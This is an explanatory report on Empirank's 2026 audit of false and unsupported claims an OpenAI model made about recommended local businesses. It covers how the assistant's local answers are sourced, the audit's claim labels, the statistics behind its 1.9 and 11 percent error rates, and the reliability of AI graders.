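# The Empirank audit of false claims about companies in OpenAI recommendations

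## How an AI assistant comes to describe a local business

In August 2026 the research firm Empirank checked what an OpenAI language model had written about 182 local businesses it recommended. The model could look up web pages while composing its answers. The evidence contradicted at least one claim about 20 of the businesses (11.0 percent). The marketing trade publication PPC Land reported that the evidence contradicted 24 of the 1,257 testable claims (1.9 percent).

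A local business here means any firm that serves customers in one area, such as a plumber, dentist or restaurant. People used to find such firms through a search engine, which returned a page of links. An assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT instead returns a few names, usually with some sentences about each. Some of those sentences praise the firm, while others make testable claims, meaning statements of fact that evidence could confirm or contradict. For example, the assistant may say that a firm opens on Sundays, covers the northern suburbs or holds a certain license.

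### From question to recommendation

If someone asks ChatGPT for "a good emergency plumber in Leeds", the model could answer from its training data, but that may be out of date because plumbing businesses open, move and close. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also select web search from a menu.

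ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries before sending it to search providers, and after the first results it may send narrower ones. In OpenAI's example, a request for good restaurants "near me" from a San Francisco internet address becomes "top restaurants San Francisco", and if ChatGPT has stored that the user is vegan, it may add the word "vegan". Two people who ask the same question can therefore trigger different searches. Promptwatch's *Inside ChatGPT's Search Engine*, a vendor's analysis of 5,000 prompts from 2025, found that ChatGPT almost always wrote two queries, with an average length of 6.4 words. The Leeds question might become "emergency plumber Leeds 24 hour" and "best rated plumbers Leeds reviews".

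For many local questions, a ChatGPT search returns structured listings as well as web pages. A structured listing is a record with a fixed field for each fact. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, which covers workplace and university accounts, names Microsoft's Bing as the search engine and mentions other data providers for structured information. *Yelp is licensing its reviews to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the data that ChatGPT returned to an account in Dubai on July 4, 2026. A question about which nearby pharmacies were open returned 28 businesses. Each record included a rating, a review count, categories, an address, coordinates, a distance in meters and whether the business was open at that moment.

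Asking for coffee "in Dubai" rather than "near me" produced an ordinary web search with a map on top. If that difference holds generally, the answer to the Leeds question, which names its city, would draw more on web pages than the answer to "plumber near me" would. But the test covered only two local queries, in one city.

Outsiders can see little of how the system then narrows the candidates to a handful. The ranking fields in the Dubai data were empty, and OpenAI says only that it weighs multiple factors and guarantees no one a place. The wording of the rewritten query seems to matter a good deal. According to research cited by PPC Land, when ChatGPT wrote a brand's name into its own query, the answer named that brand in 68.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.1 percent for brands that appeared only in the search results.

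In the last step, the model writes the description. Near Media's *ChatGPT Local Results Now Feature a Knowledge Panel* distinguished two layers in the information box that ChatGPT shows for a single business. The name, address, phone number and hours seemed to be reconciled from several providers' records, while the longer descriptions were the model's own summaries of web pages and directories. This reading calls for some caution because Near Media got it by having ChatGPT interpret the markup.

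For the Leeds plumber, the assistant might write, "Open around the clock, covers all Leeds postcodes, and its friendly engineers are on the official gas register." That sentence contains three testable claims and one compliment ("friendly"). The assistant may add a citation, which is a link to a page it gives as its source.

### Where a false statement gets in

The simplest way for an assistant to get a business wrong is to repeat a page that used to be true. For example, a plumber stops taking night calls, a directory still lists a 24-hour service, and the model repeats the listing. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) describes a real case in which the writer looked up his own company and found it listed at an address other than its current one. The same article quotes a marketer who changed a web address in his Google Business Profile, the Google listing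 that an owner usually manages, and saw the change in ChatGPT instantly. Both are single anecdotes, but together they suggest that correcting one record may fix one field quickly and leave another out of date.

An AI assistant can confuse businesses with similar names. If one Smith Plumbing trades in Leeds and another in Bradford, a search can return pages about both, and the assistant may credit the Leeds firm with the Bradford firm's awards. Even an auditor can find it hard to tell which business is meant. PPC Land reports that Empirank dropped nine of the model's recommendations because it could not safely identify the businesses. Assistants can also misattribute facts between companies whose names are not similar. *Study Finds AI System Crediting Brand Trademarks to Rival Companies*, an audit of one brand by the marketing agency AIMCLEAR, describes this problem.

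An answer can also include details that no retrieved page contains. Emergency plumbers commonly work through the night, so the model may describe one as "available 24/7" whether or not that firm is. It may also repeat something from its training text that was accurate years ago. These added details look the same as retrieved ones, and can appear before a citation to a real page that never mentions them.

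The hardest errors to trace come from wrongly combining correct facts. For example, a firm might have a Leeds office that closes at six and a Wakefield office that answers the phone all night. A listing gives the Leeds address, and the firm's website gives the night-time hours for Wakefield. If an assistant combines the two, it will describe a Leeds office that is open all night, and an owner who checks both sources will find that each is correct.

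OpenAI warns on its help page that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and it advises users to open the cited source to check whether it supports the answer.

### Which sources ChatGPT uses for local answers

An assistant's description of a local business depends heavily on the underlying records, so it matters who supplies them. Fisher (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Local Results Aren’t Coming From Foursquare (And Probably Never Really Were)*, ran the largest public test of where ChatGPT's local results come from. Fisher is a co-founder of Steady Demand, which helps local businesses appear in search results. He tested a popular claim that 60 to 70 percent of ChatGPT's local results come from Foursquare, which has a large database of places.

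The test ran 2,880 prompts covering 12 American metropolitan areas and 12 trades within 72 hours in August 2026. Fisher weighted the sample toward restaurants, bars, hotels and other categories where Foursquare should be strong. For each answer, he recorded the sites ChatGPT cited, the sites it retrieved but didn't display, and the links on its business cards, which are boxes that each present one business.

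| Provider | Attached to business cards | Retrieved, not displayed | Visibly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.83% | 2.08% | 1.04% |
| TripAdvisor | 28.90% | 20.70% | 13.55% |
| OpenTable | 16.88% | 3.58% | 1.70% |
| Resy | 8.96% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Google | 4.62% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Apple Maps | 0.00% | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Foursquare | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

*Share of runs in which each provider appeared, from Fisher; a run can include several providers.*

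Foursquare did not appear in any of the 2,879 usable runs. A separate collection of 1,728 runs, made through a different technical route, contained one Foursquare citation, for a gym in Los Angeles. Yelp, the American review site, appeared on the cards in nearly every run, including 97.92 percent of runs for plumbers.

The Yelp figure probably reflects a licensing deal. Four weeks earlier, Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) had reported that Yelp was providing its reviews, ratings, photos and business details to OpenAI under a non-exclusive license. The figure shows only that a Yelp link accompanied the card. The sentences about the business may have come from elsewhere, and ChatGPT visibly cited Yelp in only about one run in a hundred.

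The absence of links also does not prove that Foursquare's data plays no part. OpenAI and Foursquare have a partnership, and data can shape an answer without leaving a link. Fisher tried to test this indirectly by comparing the businesses ChatGPT named with ranked lists from Google and Foursquare for the same city and trade. He measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of names two lists share divided by the number of distinct names across both. Over 137 comparisons, the average was 7.5 percent with Google and 5.7 percent with Foursquare. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) and counts against a hidden Foursquare influence, but both averages are low, meaning ChatGPT's picks did not closely resemble either list.

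Google's role is less clear. Three weeks before the details of the Yelp deal came out, every business in the Dubai data carried a Google identification number. SOCi, a marketing software vendor, noticed Google reviews in some ChatGPT local results even though Google had reportedly refused OpenAI access to its search data. The Dubai and American findings may both be right, for different countries and months. Neither covers Britain, so one can only guess which records would lie behind the Leeds answer.

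The mix of sources has also changed since the audit. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* announced a service that lets companies claim their listing and manage the information in it. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* tells owners that the assistant "may use this information to answer customer questions", wording that does not guarantee their version will prevail over others.

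### The trade behind the studies

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from companies with a commercial interest in them. Answer engine optimization (AEO) is the practice of getting companies named and described favorably in AI answers. It grew out of search engine optimization, which aims to raise websites' rankings in Google's results. AEO firms sell monitoring, which tracks how often an assistant mentions a client, and correction, which involves rewriting pages and listings to change the assistant's answer. More than 20 companies now offer tools that they say measure a brand's presence in AI answers, PPC Land reports, and two of these tools can return materially different results for the same brand in the same week.

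An alarming figure is good advertising for a firm that sells AEO services. If one recommended business in nine has a false claim attached to it, every business owner has a reason to pay for a check. Empirank works in this field, and its audit ends by advising agencies to verify the facts attached to each mention they monitor. Steady Demand also sells AEO services. This commercial interest is a reason to look at the sample and method before the headline figure, though it does not make the numbers wrong, and few others have collected such data.

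Some vendor research looks weak on close examination. Profound, an AI visibility company, reported that ChatGPT's results overlap with Google's top ten by only 8 to 12 percent. Search Engine Land examined this widely shared finding and found that it rested on two queries, repeated a few hundred times.

The Foursquare claim went wrong in a different way. Fisher traced it to a May 2025 study by a Spanish consultant, which used 50 prompts in five Spanish cities and counted only the business that ChatGPT placed first. Fisher found eight later retellings, seven of which omitted every caveat. The original study may well have been correct about Spain.

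### Named, cited, and accurately described

Three separate things can be measured in an answer about the Leeds plumber: whether it names the firm, whether it cites the firm's website as a source, and whether its statements about the firm are true. The plumber can still lose customers if the answer names the firm and cites its website but gives the wrong hours.

The tools that companies can buy mostly count names and citations. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, released a dashboard in August 2026 that puts likely customer questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, several times each because the answers vary. Conroy and Galilee, in *From ranking to recommended*, list its four main figures:

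- mention rate, or how often the assistants name the brand
- citation rate, the share of answers in a category that cite its site
- prominence, which reflects how early a citation comes and how much of the answer draws on it
- share of voice, the brand's slice of citations against its competitors'

None of the four would move if every statement in the answers were false.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body for online advertising, went further in its guidelines *Measuring Visibility in the AI Era*, also from August 2026. They arrange the metrics in four levels: presence, prominence, portrayal and persuasion. Mention rate and citation rate belong to the first level, and accuracy belongs to the third. According to PPC Land, the IAB defines two error rates for accuracy and wants vendors to report them separately. A hallucination is an attribute that the model fabricates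 or credits to a real source that does not support it. A factual inaccuracy is an error that the model copies faithfully from a source. The plumber's stale directory entry would count as a factual inaccuracy, and the owner can try to get the entry changed. The invented night service would be a hallucination, which the IAB treats as the AI company's problem.

In AdExchanger's *IAB’s New Advice On How To Measure AI Search Visibility*, Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, said that hallucinations have declined and that copied errors worry her more.

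The IAB wants vendors to check claims against a reference record that the brand itself supplies and the audit treats as true. This is sensible for opening hours, which the owner knows best, but it is a weakness for licenses and awards because it lets a company vouch for its own credentials.

Practice lags far behind the guidelines. According to the IAB, 16 percent of brands systematically track their AI visibility in any form. OpenAI's new service for businesses also has a dashboard, which shows owners their mentions, clicks, and the topics that led people to the business (Sterling, 2026, *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*).

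## How the Empirank audit was done and what it found

James Tandy, the founder of Empirank, wrote the audit and published it on August 18, 2026, under the internal number AIV-009. Six days later he emailed it to PPC Land, which reported the figures in detail the same day.

### From 3,000 businesses to 1,257 claims

Empirank started with a pool of 3,000 local businesses and kept those that a search-enabled OpenAI model recommended in response to local queries. After dropping the nine recommendations it could not identify, it had 182 businesses left, about 6 percent of the pool.

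Empirank dropped the nine before it judged any claims. This order makes sense, since an auditor cannot check a firm's opening hours without knowing which firm it is. But it also removes the answers in which the model is most likely to have mixed up two firms, and a customer reading those answers could not have identified the firm either. LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) suggests that such mix-ups may not be rare, though the same press release launches a service that protects brands from AI errors.

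The audit covered only businesses that the model recommended. The model might describe other businesses less accurately, because a little-known firm has fewer pages about it to draw on. *ChatGPT names 3.4% of tested local firms with under 25 reviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a test by 8ight.AI, a Canadian company that sells AI visibility services. ChatGPT seldom named firms with few reviews in that test, so Empirank's 182 businesses probably had more written about them than a typical local firm does.

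The model's answers about the 182 businesses contained 1,515 statements, or about eight per business. Empirank set aside the ones that no evidence could settle. Fernandez (2026), who runs a marketing agency in Southeast Asia, reports in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim* that there were 258 of these, such as descriptions of a place as popular or welcoming. The other 1,257 were testable claims, about seven per business.

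These totals depend on how finely an auditor divides sentences into claims. If an assistant writes that a plumber "repairs boilers, clears drains and fits bathrooms", one auditor may count one claim and another three. Finer division adds claims, most of them probably correct, so it tends to lower the claim-level error rate (incorrect claims divided by all claims tested). It has much less effect on the business-level error rate, the share of businesses with at least one incorrect claim, because a single error is enough for a business to count. Press accounts of the audit do not give Empirank's rule for dividing sentences.

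### How Empirank labeled the claims

Each testable claim received one label. The examples here are invented and concern a plumber in Leeds.

- Confirmed correct means that the evidence directly supports the claim. The assistant writes that the plumber has an office on Kirkstall Road, and the firm's website gives an address there.
- Incorrect means that the evidence contradicts the claim. The assistant writes that the plumber works on Sundays, but the website and the Google listing both show the firm as closed.
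- Unsupported means that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. The assistant writes that the firm has traded since 1998, and no page the auditor finds mentions a founding year.
- Ambiguous means that the wording or the evidence does not allow a reliable decision. The assistant writes that the plumber "serves the Leeds area", while the website lists some Leeds postcodes and omits others.

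Fernandez mentions a fifth possible label, outdated, which Empirank gave to no claim. This is a little surprising, because an assistant can easily repeat an old page. The reason may be that to call a claim outdated, an auditor has to show that it was once correct, which takes an old copy of a page or a dated notice of the change. Some of the claims that Empirank labeled incorrect could therefore be outdated.

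The audit may have counted other outdated facts as correct. If the assistant repeats an old directory entry and the auditor checks it against the same directory, the auditor will mark the claim as confirmed correct. Empirank's evidence included pages run by the businesses themselves and pages run by others. PPC Land does not report which kind Empirank relied on when they disagreed, or whether Empirank contacted any of the businesses.

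The number of unsupported claims also depends on how thoroughly the auditor searches. If the auditor checks only the plumber's website and Google listing, the founding year stays unsupported, even though a short phone call to the owner might settle it.

### The results by claim and by business

| Label | Claims | Share of all testable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed correct | 749 | 59.6% |
| Unsupported | 479 | 38.1% |
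| Incorrect | 24 | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 0.4% |
| Outdated | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,257 | 100% |

*How Empirank labeled the testable claims, from PPC Land and Fernandez.*

On average, the model made about seven testable claims about each business. The evidence confirmed four of them and did not settle another two or three. Roughly one claim in 52 was wrong.

Empirank also found that 96.9 percent of the 773 claims that the evidence clearly confirmed or contradicted were correct. According to PPC Land, Empirank considered this reassuring about statements backed by evidence but declined to use it as an overall accuracy rate, because it leaves out the 479 unsupported claims. That caution seems right, because the claims that are easiest to check are probably also the ones the model gets right most often. If a fact appears on a public page, the model can copy it and the auditor can confirm it.

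The 24 incorrect claims concerned 20 of the 182 businesses, or 11.0 percent. At least 16 of those 20 had exactly one incorrect claim, because only four claims remain after counting one for each business. The errors were therefore not concentrated in a few businesses.

Five businesses, or 2.7 percent, had at least one error that Empirank rated high severity. Neither PPC Land nor Fernandez explains how Empirank rated severity. Empirank advises companies to prioritize errors about location, availability, credentials, services and branches because it considers them more likely to change what a customer does. It may have rated severity the same way, in which case a wrong branch address would rank above a wrong founding year.

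The remaining 162 businesses had no contradicted claims, but some of what the model wrote about them could still be wrong. Many of them probably had unsupported claims, since the audit found 479 in all. The published figures do not show how many businesses had every claim confirmed.

### Results by type of claim

The evidence confirmed 99.5 percent of the 182 claims about identity, or 181 of them. Since there were also 182 businesses, Empirank probably counted one identity claim for each, such as that a firm of that name exists in that town. If so, the score is high partly because Empirank had already removed recommendations when it could not establish the business's identity. The score is weak evidence that the model rarely confuses one company with another.

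The identity claims also raise the overall share of confirmed claims. The auditor could confirm only 568 of the other 1,075 claims, or 52.8 percent.

Accreditation claims, which cover licenses, professional memberships, certifications and awards, had the lowest confirmation rate. The evidence confirmed five of 26 (19.2 percent). PPC Land reports that most of the unconfirmed claims lacked evidence and that few were disproved. For example, a trade body may keep its membership list on a site that is hard to search, and some certificates are displayed only in an office.

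A web search can find some official records, however. Rijo reports that in the 8ight.AI test, which covered 39 trades in the United States and the Toronto area, 25.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers cited at least one government or licensing site. Such a citation does not prove that the site confirms the firm's license, but it suggests that an auditor who searched the registers one by one could have settled some of the 21 accreditation claims that Empirank left unconfirmed. The accounts of the audit contain no mention of whether anyone did this.

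The audit provides little information about credentials, which matter a good deal to customers because they cannot easily tell whether, for example, a gas engineer is qualified. It tested 26 accreditation claims across 182 businesses and clearly confirmed five.

PPC Land gives no separate results for opening hours, addresses, services or service areas, though most of the errors were probably there. At most one of the 24 incorrect claims was about identity. Most of the 21 unconfirmed accreditation claims merely lacked evidence, so at most ten of them were incorrect. That leaves at least 13 incorrect claims about something else.

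A subheading in Sostav.ru's *В рекомендациях OpenAI нашли недостоверную информацию о каждой девятой компании* (2026), a Russian trade report on the audit, presents unconfirmed claims as errors. It states that most of the errors were in "information about companies". The article uses similar words for the 26 accreditation claims, but then explains that evidence for them was missing and that the audit had not refuted them.

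### Why Empirank keeps unsupported claims separate

Empirank counted the 479 unsupported claims separately from the incorrect ones. Together they made up 503 of 1,257 claims, or 40 percent. Empirank sells services in this field, and reporting all 503 as inaccurate would have made a far more alarming headline. Tandy rejected the combined figure because it would overstate the model's errors. "Unsupported does not mean false," he wrote in his email to PPC Land. He described the unsupported claims as a limit of the research, not an accusation against the model.

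He also had a practical reason for separating incorrect claims from unsupported ones. A company with an incorrect claim about it needs to get the error corrected. If the claim is unsupported, the company may only need to publish better evidence. The Leeds plumber whose founding year appears nowhere could add it to the firm's website, so that the next auditor could check it. A single inaccuracy rate would hide which of these problems a company has.

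Fernandez goes further and argues that the businesses are to blame for the unsupported claims at least as often as the model is. The audit does not establish this. If the assistant writes that the plumber has traded since 1998, it may have read the date on a page that has since disappeared or that the auditor missed, or it may have made the date up. Empirank gives the claim the same label in all three cases, but only the last is clearly the model's fault.

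An invented founding year would count as a hallucination under the IAB's guidelines. Some of the 479 unsupported claims could be hallucinations of this kind, including a few that happen to be true. Empirank was right not to call them false, but its labels can't be used to estimate how many are hallucinations.

### The limits that Empirank states

Empirank tested one OpenAI configuration in August 2026 and warns that results may differ for other models, interfaces or dates. The audit covers the 182 recommended businesses, not the full pool of 3,000.

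Empirank saved the model's replies and judged the saved text, so anyone with the file could recheck the same words later. But the saved answers go out of date quickly. According to PPC Land, the search data company SISTRIX found that ChatGPT replaced 74 percent of its citations each week, compared with 56 percent for Google's AI Mode. A second audit a week later might therefore have drawn on largely different pages. Empirank has not reported repeating its test, although it advises companies to rerun their prompts after they correct a source.

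AI agents carried out the quality control with no human reviewers, so, as Fernandez remarks, machines reviewed an audit of machine output. This is a cheap way to check more than a thousand claims, and it may work well for simple comparisons such as matching a telephone number to a listing. It is riskier when two pages conflict or two firms share a name, because an agent that searches the web can be misled by the same outdated directory as the model it is checking. It is not clear from the press accounts who assigned the original labels, which models did the reviewing, or how often their findings differed from those labels. Only 24 claims were labeled incorrect, so a few mistakes in either direction would noticeably change the error count.

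The other stated limits concern citations. Empirank recorded whether a recommendation came with a citation but did not trace each claim to a cited page. Only 12 of the 182 businesses had no citation, too few for a reliable comparison with the rest.

### What the published accounts leave out

PPC Land, Fernandez and Sostav.ru do not name the model. PPC Land calls it a "search-enabled OpenAI configuration", which could mean ChatGPT or a model that Empirank accessed through OpenAI's API for software developers.

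The difference could affect what the model wrote. Rijo reports that 8ight.AI used the API in September 2026 and that none of ChatGPT's 1,412 answers cited Yelp. But in Fisher's August test, ChatGPT's business cards came with a Yelp link in nearly every run. Axios had reported that Yelp's branding and links would appear whenever OpenAI used its content. If that holds for the API too, 8ight.AI's answers probably did not draw on Yelp's licensed records. Without knowing whether Empirank used the API, it is hard to judge how closely its 182 descriptions match what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have seen that month.

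Fernandez notes that the study does not name the countries or languages of its queries. This matters because the companies that supply ChatGPT's local data seem to vary by country. A British plumber cannot tell whether the audit included any British firms, and Fernandez advises Thai marketers not to present 11 percent as a Thai error rate.

The accounts also do not quote the prompts or give the number used. A prompt's wording can change which businesses a model recommends and how much it writes about them. If Empirank asked for opening hours and qualifications, for example, it would have collected more testable claims than if it asked only for a good plumber.

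Other vendors have published more about their methods. 8ight.AI gives its exact question ("Who is the best {trade} in {city}? Name specific businesses."), the models, the dates and the number of places it covered. It has released the code it uses to check whether an answer names a business, and it discloses that it collected only 218 answers from Anthropic's Claude because its credits ran out. Zarla (2026), which offers websites to small businesses, says its study of AI recommendations used the top 20 Google results for each trade and city.

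The most important omission is that none of the three accounts quotes any of the 24 wrong claims. Readers cannot tell whether a typical error was a closing time half an hour out or an address in the wrong town. Empirank could show each claim beside the evidence that contradicted it without naming the businesses. There are fair reasons to leave the names out, and neither 8ight.AI nor Zarla names the firms in its study. Empirank's own study page, which Sostav.ru links to, may contain some of these details.

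## What the 11 percent figure can and cannot show

The audit's two error rates, 1.9 percent of claims and 11.0 percent of businesses, are based on the same 24 mistakes. The calculations below, which are not Empirank's, apply standard formulas to its published counts to show how the rates are related and how much each could vary.

### How 1.9 percent becomes 11 percent

If each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, a business with n claims has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the audit, 24 of 1,257 claims were wrong, so p was 1.9 percent, and businesses averaged 6.9 claims each. With these values, the formula gives 12.5 percent, or about 23 of the 182 businesses, compared with the 20 that Empirank found.

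Almost the whole gap between the two rates therefore comes from each business having about seven chances to be described wrongly. The observed number is slightly below the predicted one, perhaps by chance and perhaps because some errors came in pairs. For example, if the assistant relies on an old listing for a plumber who has moved, it may get both the address and the phone number wrong.

The business-level rate climbs quickly as descriptions get longer:

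| Testable claims per business | Businesses with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 7 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 31.9% |
| 50 | 61.7% |

*Expected business-level error rate when 1.9 percent of claims are wrong and errors are independent.*

The model is equally accurate in every row. With 20 facts about each plumber instead of seven, it would have to cut its claim-level error rate to about 0.6 percent to keep the business-level rate at 11 percent. Two audits can therefore report very different business-level rates for equally accurate models, simply because one model writes more. (The table assumes that the extra claims are extra facts, not the same sentences cut more finely.)

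The relevant rate depends on who is using it. PPC Land argues that marketing agencies should look at the business-level rate because they are responsible for specific clients. If the model recommends 30 of an agency's clients, the agency would expect it to make false claims about roughly three of them.

Fernandez warns that 11 percent is not a per-answer error rate. The rate per answer could well be higher, because a customer usually reads about several firms at once. If an answer recommends three plumbers and each has an independent 11 percent chance of a false claim, about 30 percent of such answers would contain at least one false claim.

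### How far chance could move the figures

Twenty is a small count, and another 182 recommendations from the same model would probably have produced a different one. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small counts because its limits never fall below zero. With p̂ for the observed share, N for the number of businesses and z = 1.96, the limits are:

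(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The 11 percent figure comes from 20 of 182 businesses, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 16 percent. If a similar audit of another assistant found 8 or 15 percent, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The high-severity figure is much less certain. It is based on five of 182 businesses, so the true rate could be anywhere in an interval of about 1 to 6 percent, or one in 85 to one in 16. That range is too wide to help an owner decide whether serious errors justify paying for regular checks.

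These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are based on the assumptions that Empirank labeled every claim correctly, that the 182 businesses are typical of those the model recommends, and that none of the 479 unsupported claims are false.

### What the unsupported claims could add

The claim-level error rate is 1.9 percent only if every unsupported claim is true. If the unsupported claims are false as often as the 773 claims that the evidence confirmed or contradicted, the rate is 3.1 percent. If they are all false, it is 40 percent.

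| Unsupported claims that are false | Total false claims | Claim-level error rate | Business-level error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1.9% | 11% (observed) |
| 3.1%, as among settled claims | 39 | 3.1% | about 20% |
| 10% | 72 | 5.7% | about 33% |
| 25% | 144 | 11.4% | about 57% |
| All | 503 | 40.0% | about 97% |

*Business-level rates below the first row assume that false claims are spread evenly.*

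The 40 percent case is very unlikely, because it would mean that the auditor found evidence for every true statement the model made. The 3.1 percent case probably underestimates the model's errors, because the model could not have copied a fact that no page contains. Even so, it would nearly double the share of businesses with an error, to about one in five. The small number of proven errors is therefore weaker evidence about the businesses than it seems.

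A much larger experiment produced a similar split. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. An AI judge then compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia. It found that Wikipedia supported 68.4 percent of the claims and contradicted 1.2 percent, and it could not confirm or refute the remaining 30.5 percent.

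For subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the judge used a selection of reputable websites instead. The unverifiable share rose to 41.8 percent, and the contradicted share fell by half, to 0.6 percent. The contradicted share probably fell because the judge had fewer statements that could contradict a mistake, not because the model knew obscure subjects better than well-known ones.

The same thing could happen with local businesses. If a plumber has only a one-page website and a directory listing, the model could invent a founding year, two awards and a specialty in heat pumps without contradicting anything. Empirank's 1.9 percent therefore depends partly on how much information about the businesses is online.

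Phoning owners would narrow the range considerably. If an auditor checked 50 randomly chosen unsupported claims this way and found five false, the 95 percent interval for the share of false claims among all 479 would run from about 4 to 21 percent. That is still wide, but it would rule out the best and worst cases in the table.

### What the sample leaves out

If the model had described the wrong business in all nine recommendations that Empirank dropped, 29 of 191 recommendations, or 15 percent, would have been faulty. This is a pessimistic assumption, since a firm can be hard to identify simply because it has a common name or no website. But without those nine, the audit can't measure how often the model confuses one business with another.

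The nine make up 4.7 percent of the 191 recommendations. This is close to LLM Listed's claim that assistants confuse one in 20 companies with another business. The two figures measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence.

*When AI Has Nothing On Your Company, It Describes Someone Else* (Forrester, 2026) argues that the model describes the wrong company with full confidence, and that a company will never find this kind of error by auditing its own content. Empirank was in a better position to catch such cases because it read the model's answers rather than the companies' pages, but it would have needed to investigate the nine instead of dropping them.

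The 11 percent figure covers only businesses that the model recommended, which affects what an owner should conclude from it. Of the 3,000 businesses in the original pool, 20 (about 0.7 percent) were both recommended and described with a proven error. Far more were not recommended at all.

### How reliable AI graders are

AI agents handled the audit's quality control, and when real errors are rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the error count. If AI graders marked 1 percent of correct claims as incorrect, they would produce about 12 false alarms among 1,257 claims, or half of the 24 reported errors. At 2 percent, false alarms could account for all 24.

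*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule. Let θ be the true accuracy of the answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. On average, the judge reports an accuracy of (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). It therefore reports too many errors when θ is above (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too few when θ is below that value.

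In their example, the judge rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones, which puts the turning point at 75 percent accuracy. If that judge graded a model that was right 98 percent of the time, it would report an error rate of about 11 percent instead of 2. Empirank's graders ended up with only 24 incorrect claims, so they can have rejected at most about 2 percent of correct claims, compared with 10 percent in the example.

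Rearranging the formula gives a corrected error rate, which is the difference between the reported error rate and the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the share of real errors caught and the false-alarm rate. If Empirank's graders caught 80 percent of real errors and raised no false alarms, the true claim-level rate would be 2.4 percent. If they caught the same share but wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound claims, it would be about 1.2 percent.

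Such corrections need a reliable estimate of how often the judge makes mistakes, normally from a set of claims that people have also labeled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can become much less reliable as the quality of the judge falls.

Recent tests suggest that AI graders still make many mistakes on difficult material. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a panel of three AI models on 29,320 claims, each paired with a source document and a human label. The panel accepted 81.9 percent of the supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of the unsupported ones, matching the best published checkers. One of the models working alone accepted more supported claims (89.1 percent) but caught fewer unsupported ones (66.6 percent). Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they released its verdict on every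 claim so that others can check the score.

The benchmark does not distinguish claims that the document contradicts from claims that it never mentions, so its results apply mainly to Empirank's distinction between confirmed and unsupported claims. If Empirank's graders had made mistakes at the same rates as the panel, they would have left about 140 supported claims out of the confirmed group and included about 110 unsupported ones. These mistakes would nearly cancel, so the totals could be roughly right even if one label in five were wrong. The corrected share of supported claims would be 62 percent instead of 60.

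Business facts are probably easier to grade than much of this benchmark, since matching a phone number takes less judgment than checking an expert's long answer. Empirank also split the descriptions into single claims, which seems to help. In the benchmark's news summaries, which are mostly accurate, the panel caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one model alone caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of the improvement to checking one sentence at a time.

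Some graders are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared an AI judge with human raters. The judge rejected answers that the raters accepted in 10.8 percent of all cases, and accepted answers they rejected in 0.9 percent. It therefore put the error rate of the answers at 37.9 percent, while the raters put it at 28.0 percent. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

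Rounding can also cause false alarms. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that one AI judge rejected any claim with a rounded number until the researchers changed its instructions. A judge like that might mark "nearly 200 reviews" as incorrect for a plumber with 194.

The mistake most relevant to the audit is marking a claim as contradicted when the evidence doesn't address it. Saeed and Razniewski explicitly told their judge model not to do this and gave it worked examples. A human expert still agreed with only 82 percent of its "refuted" verdicts on Wikipedia evidence and 70 percent on web evidence, though the web figure is based on ten claims. At those rates, between four and seven of Empirank's 24 incorrect claims would belong under another label, most of them probably under "unsupported". Saeed and Razniewski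 used a small, cheap model as their judge, so these rates may overstate the errors in Empirank's audit.

A grader can also decline to decide. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes factual grading by AI as an open challenge and proposes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and gives no verdict if it is still uncertain afterward. Empirank's "ambiguous" label was a similar option, but Empirank applied it to only five claims.

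One person could check for false alarms in an afternoon by comparing the 24 claims marked incorrect with the evidence. Missed errors are harder to find because they are scattered among the 749 confirmed claims. An auditor would need to recheck a few hundred of those to estimate how many errors were missed.

### Whether a second run would give the same result

Empirank tested one saved set of answers, but assistants rarely give the same recommendations twice. MediaPost's *AI Brand Recommendations* describes an experiment by the research firm SparkToro in which 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI a total of 2,961 times. ChatGPT and Google's AI had less than a one in 100 chance of giving the same list of brands in two answers to the same prompt. Some answers named two or three brands and others ten or more.

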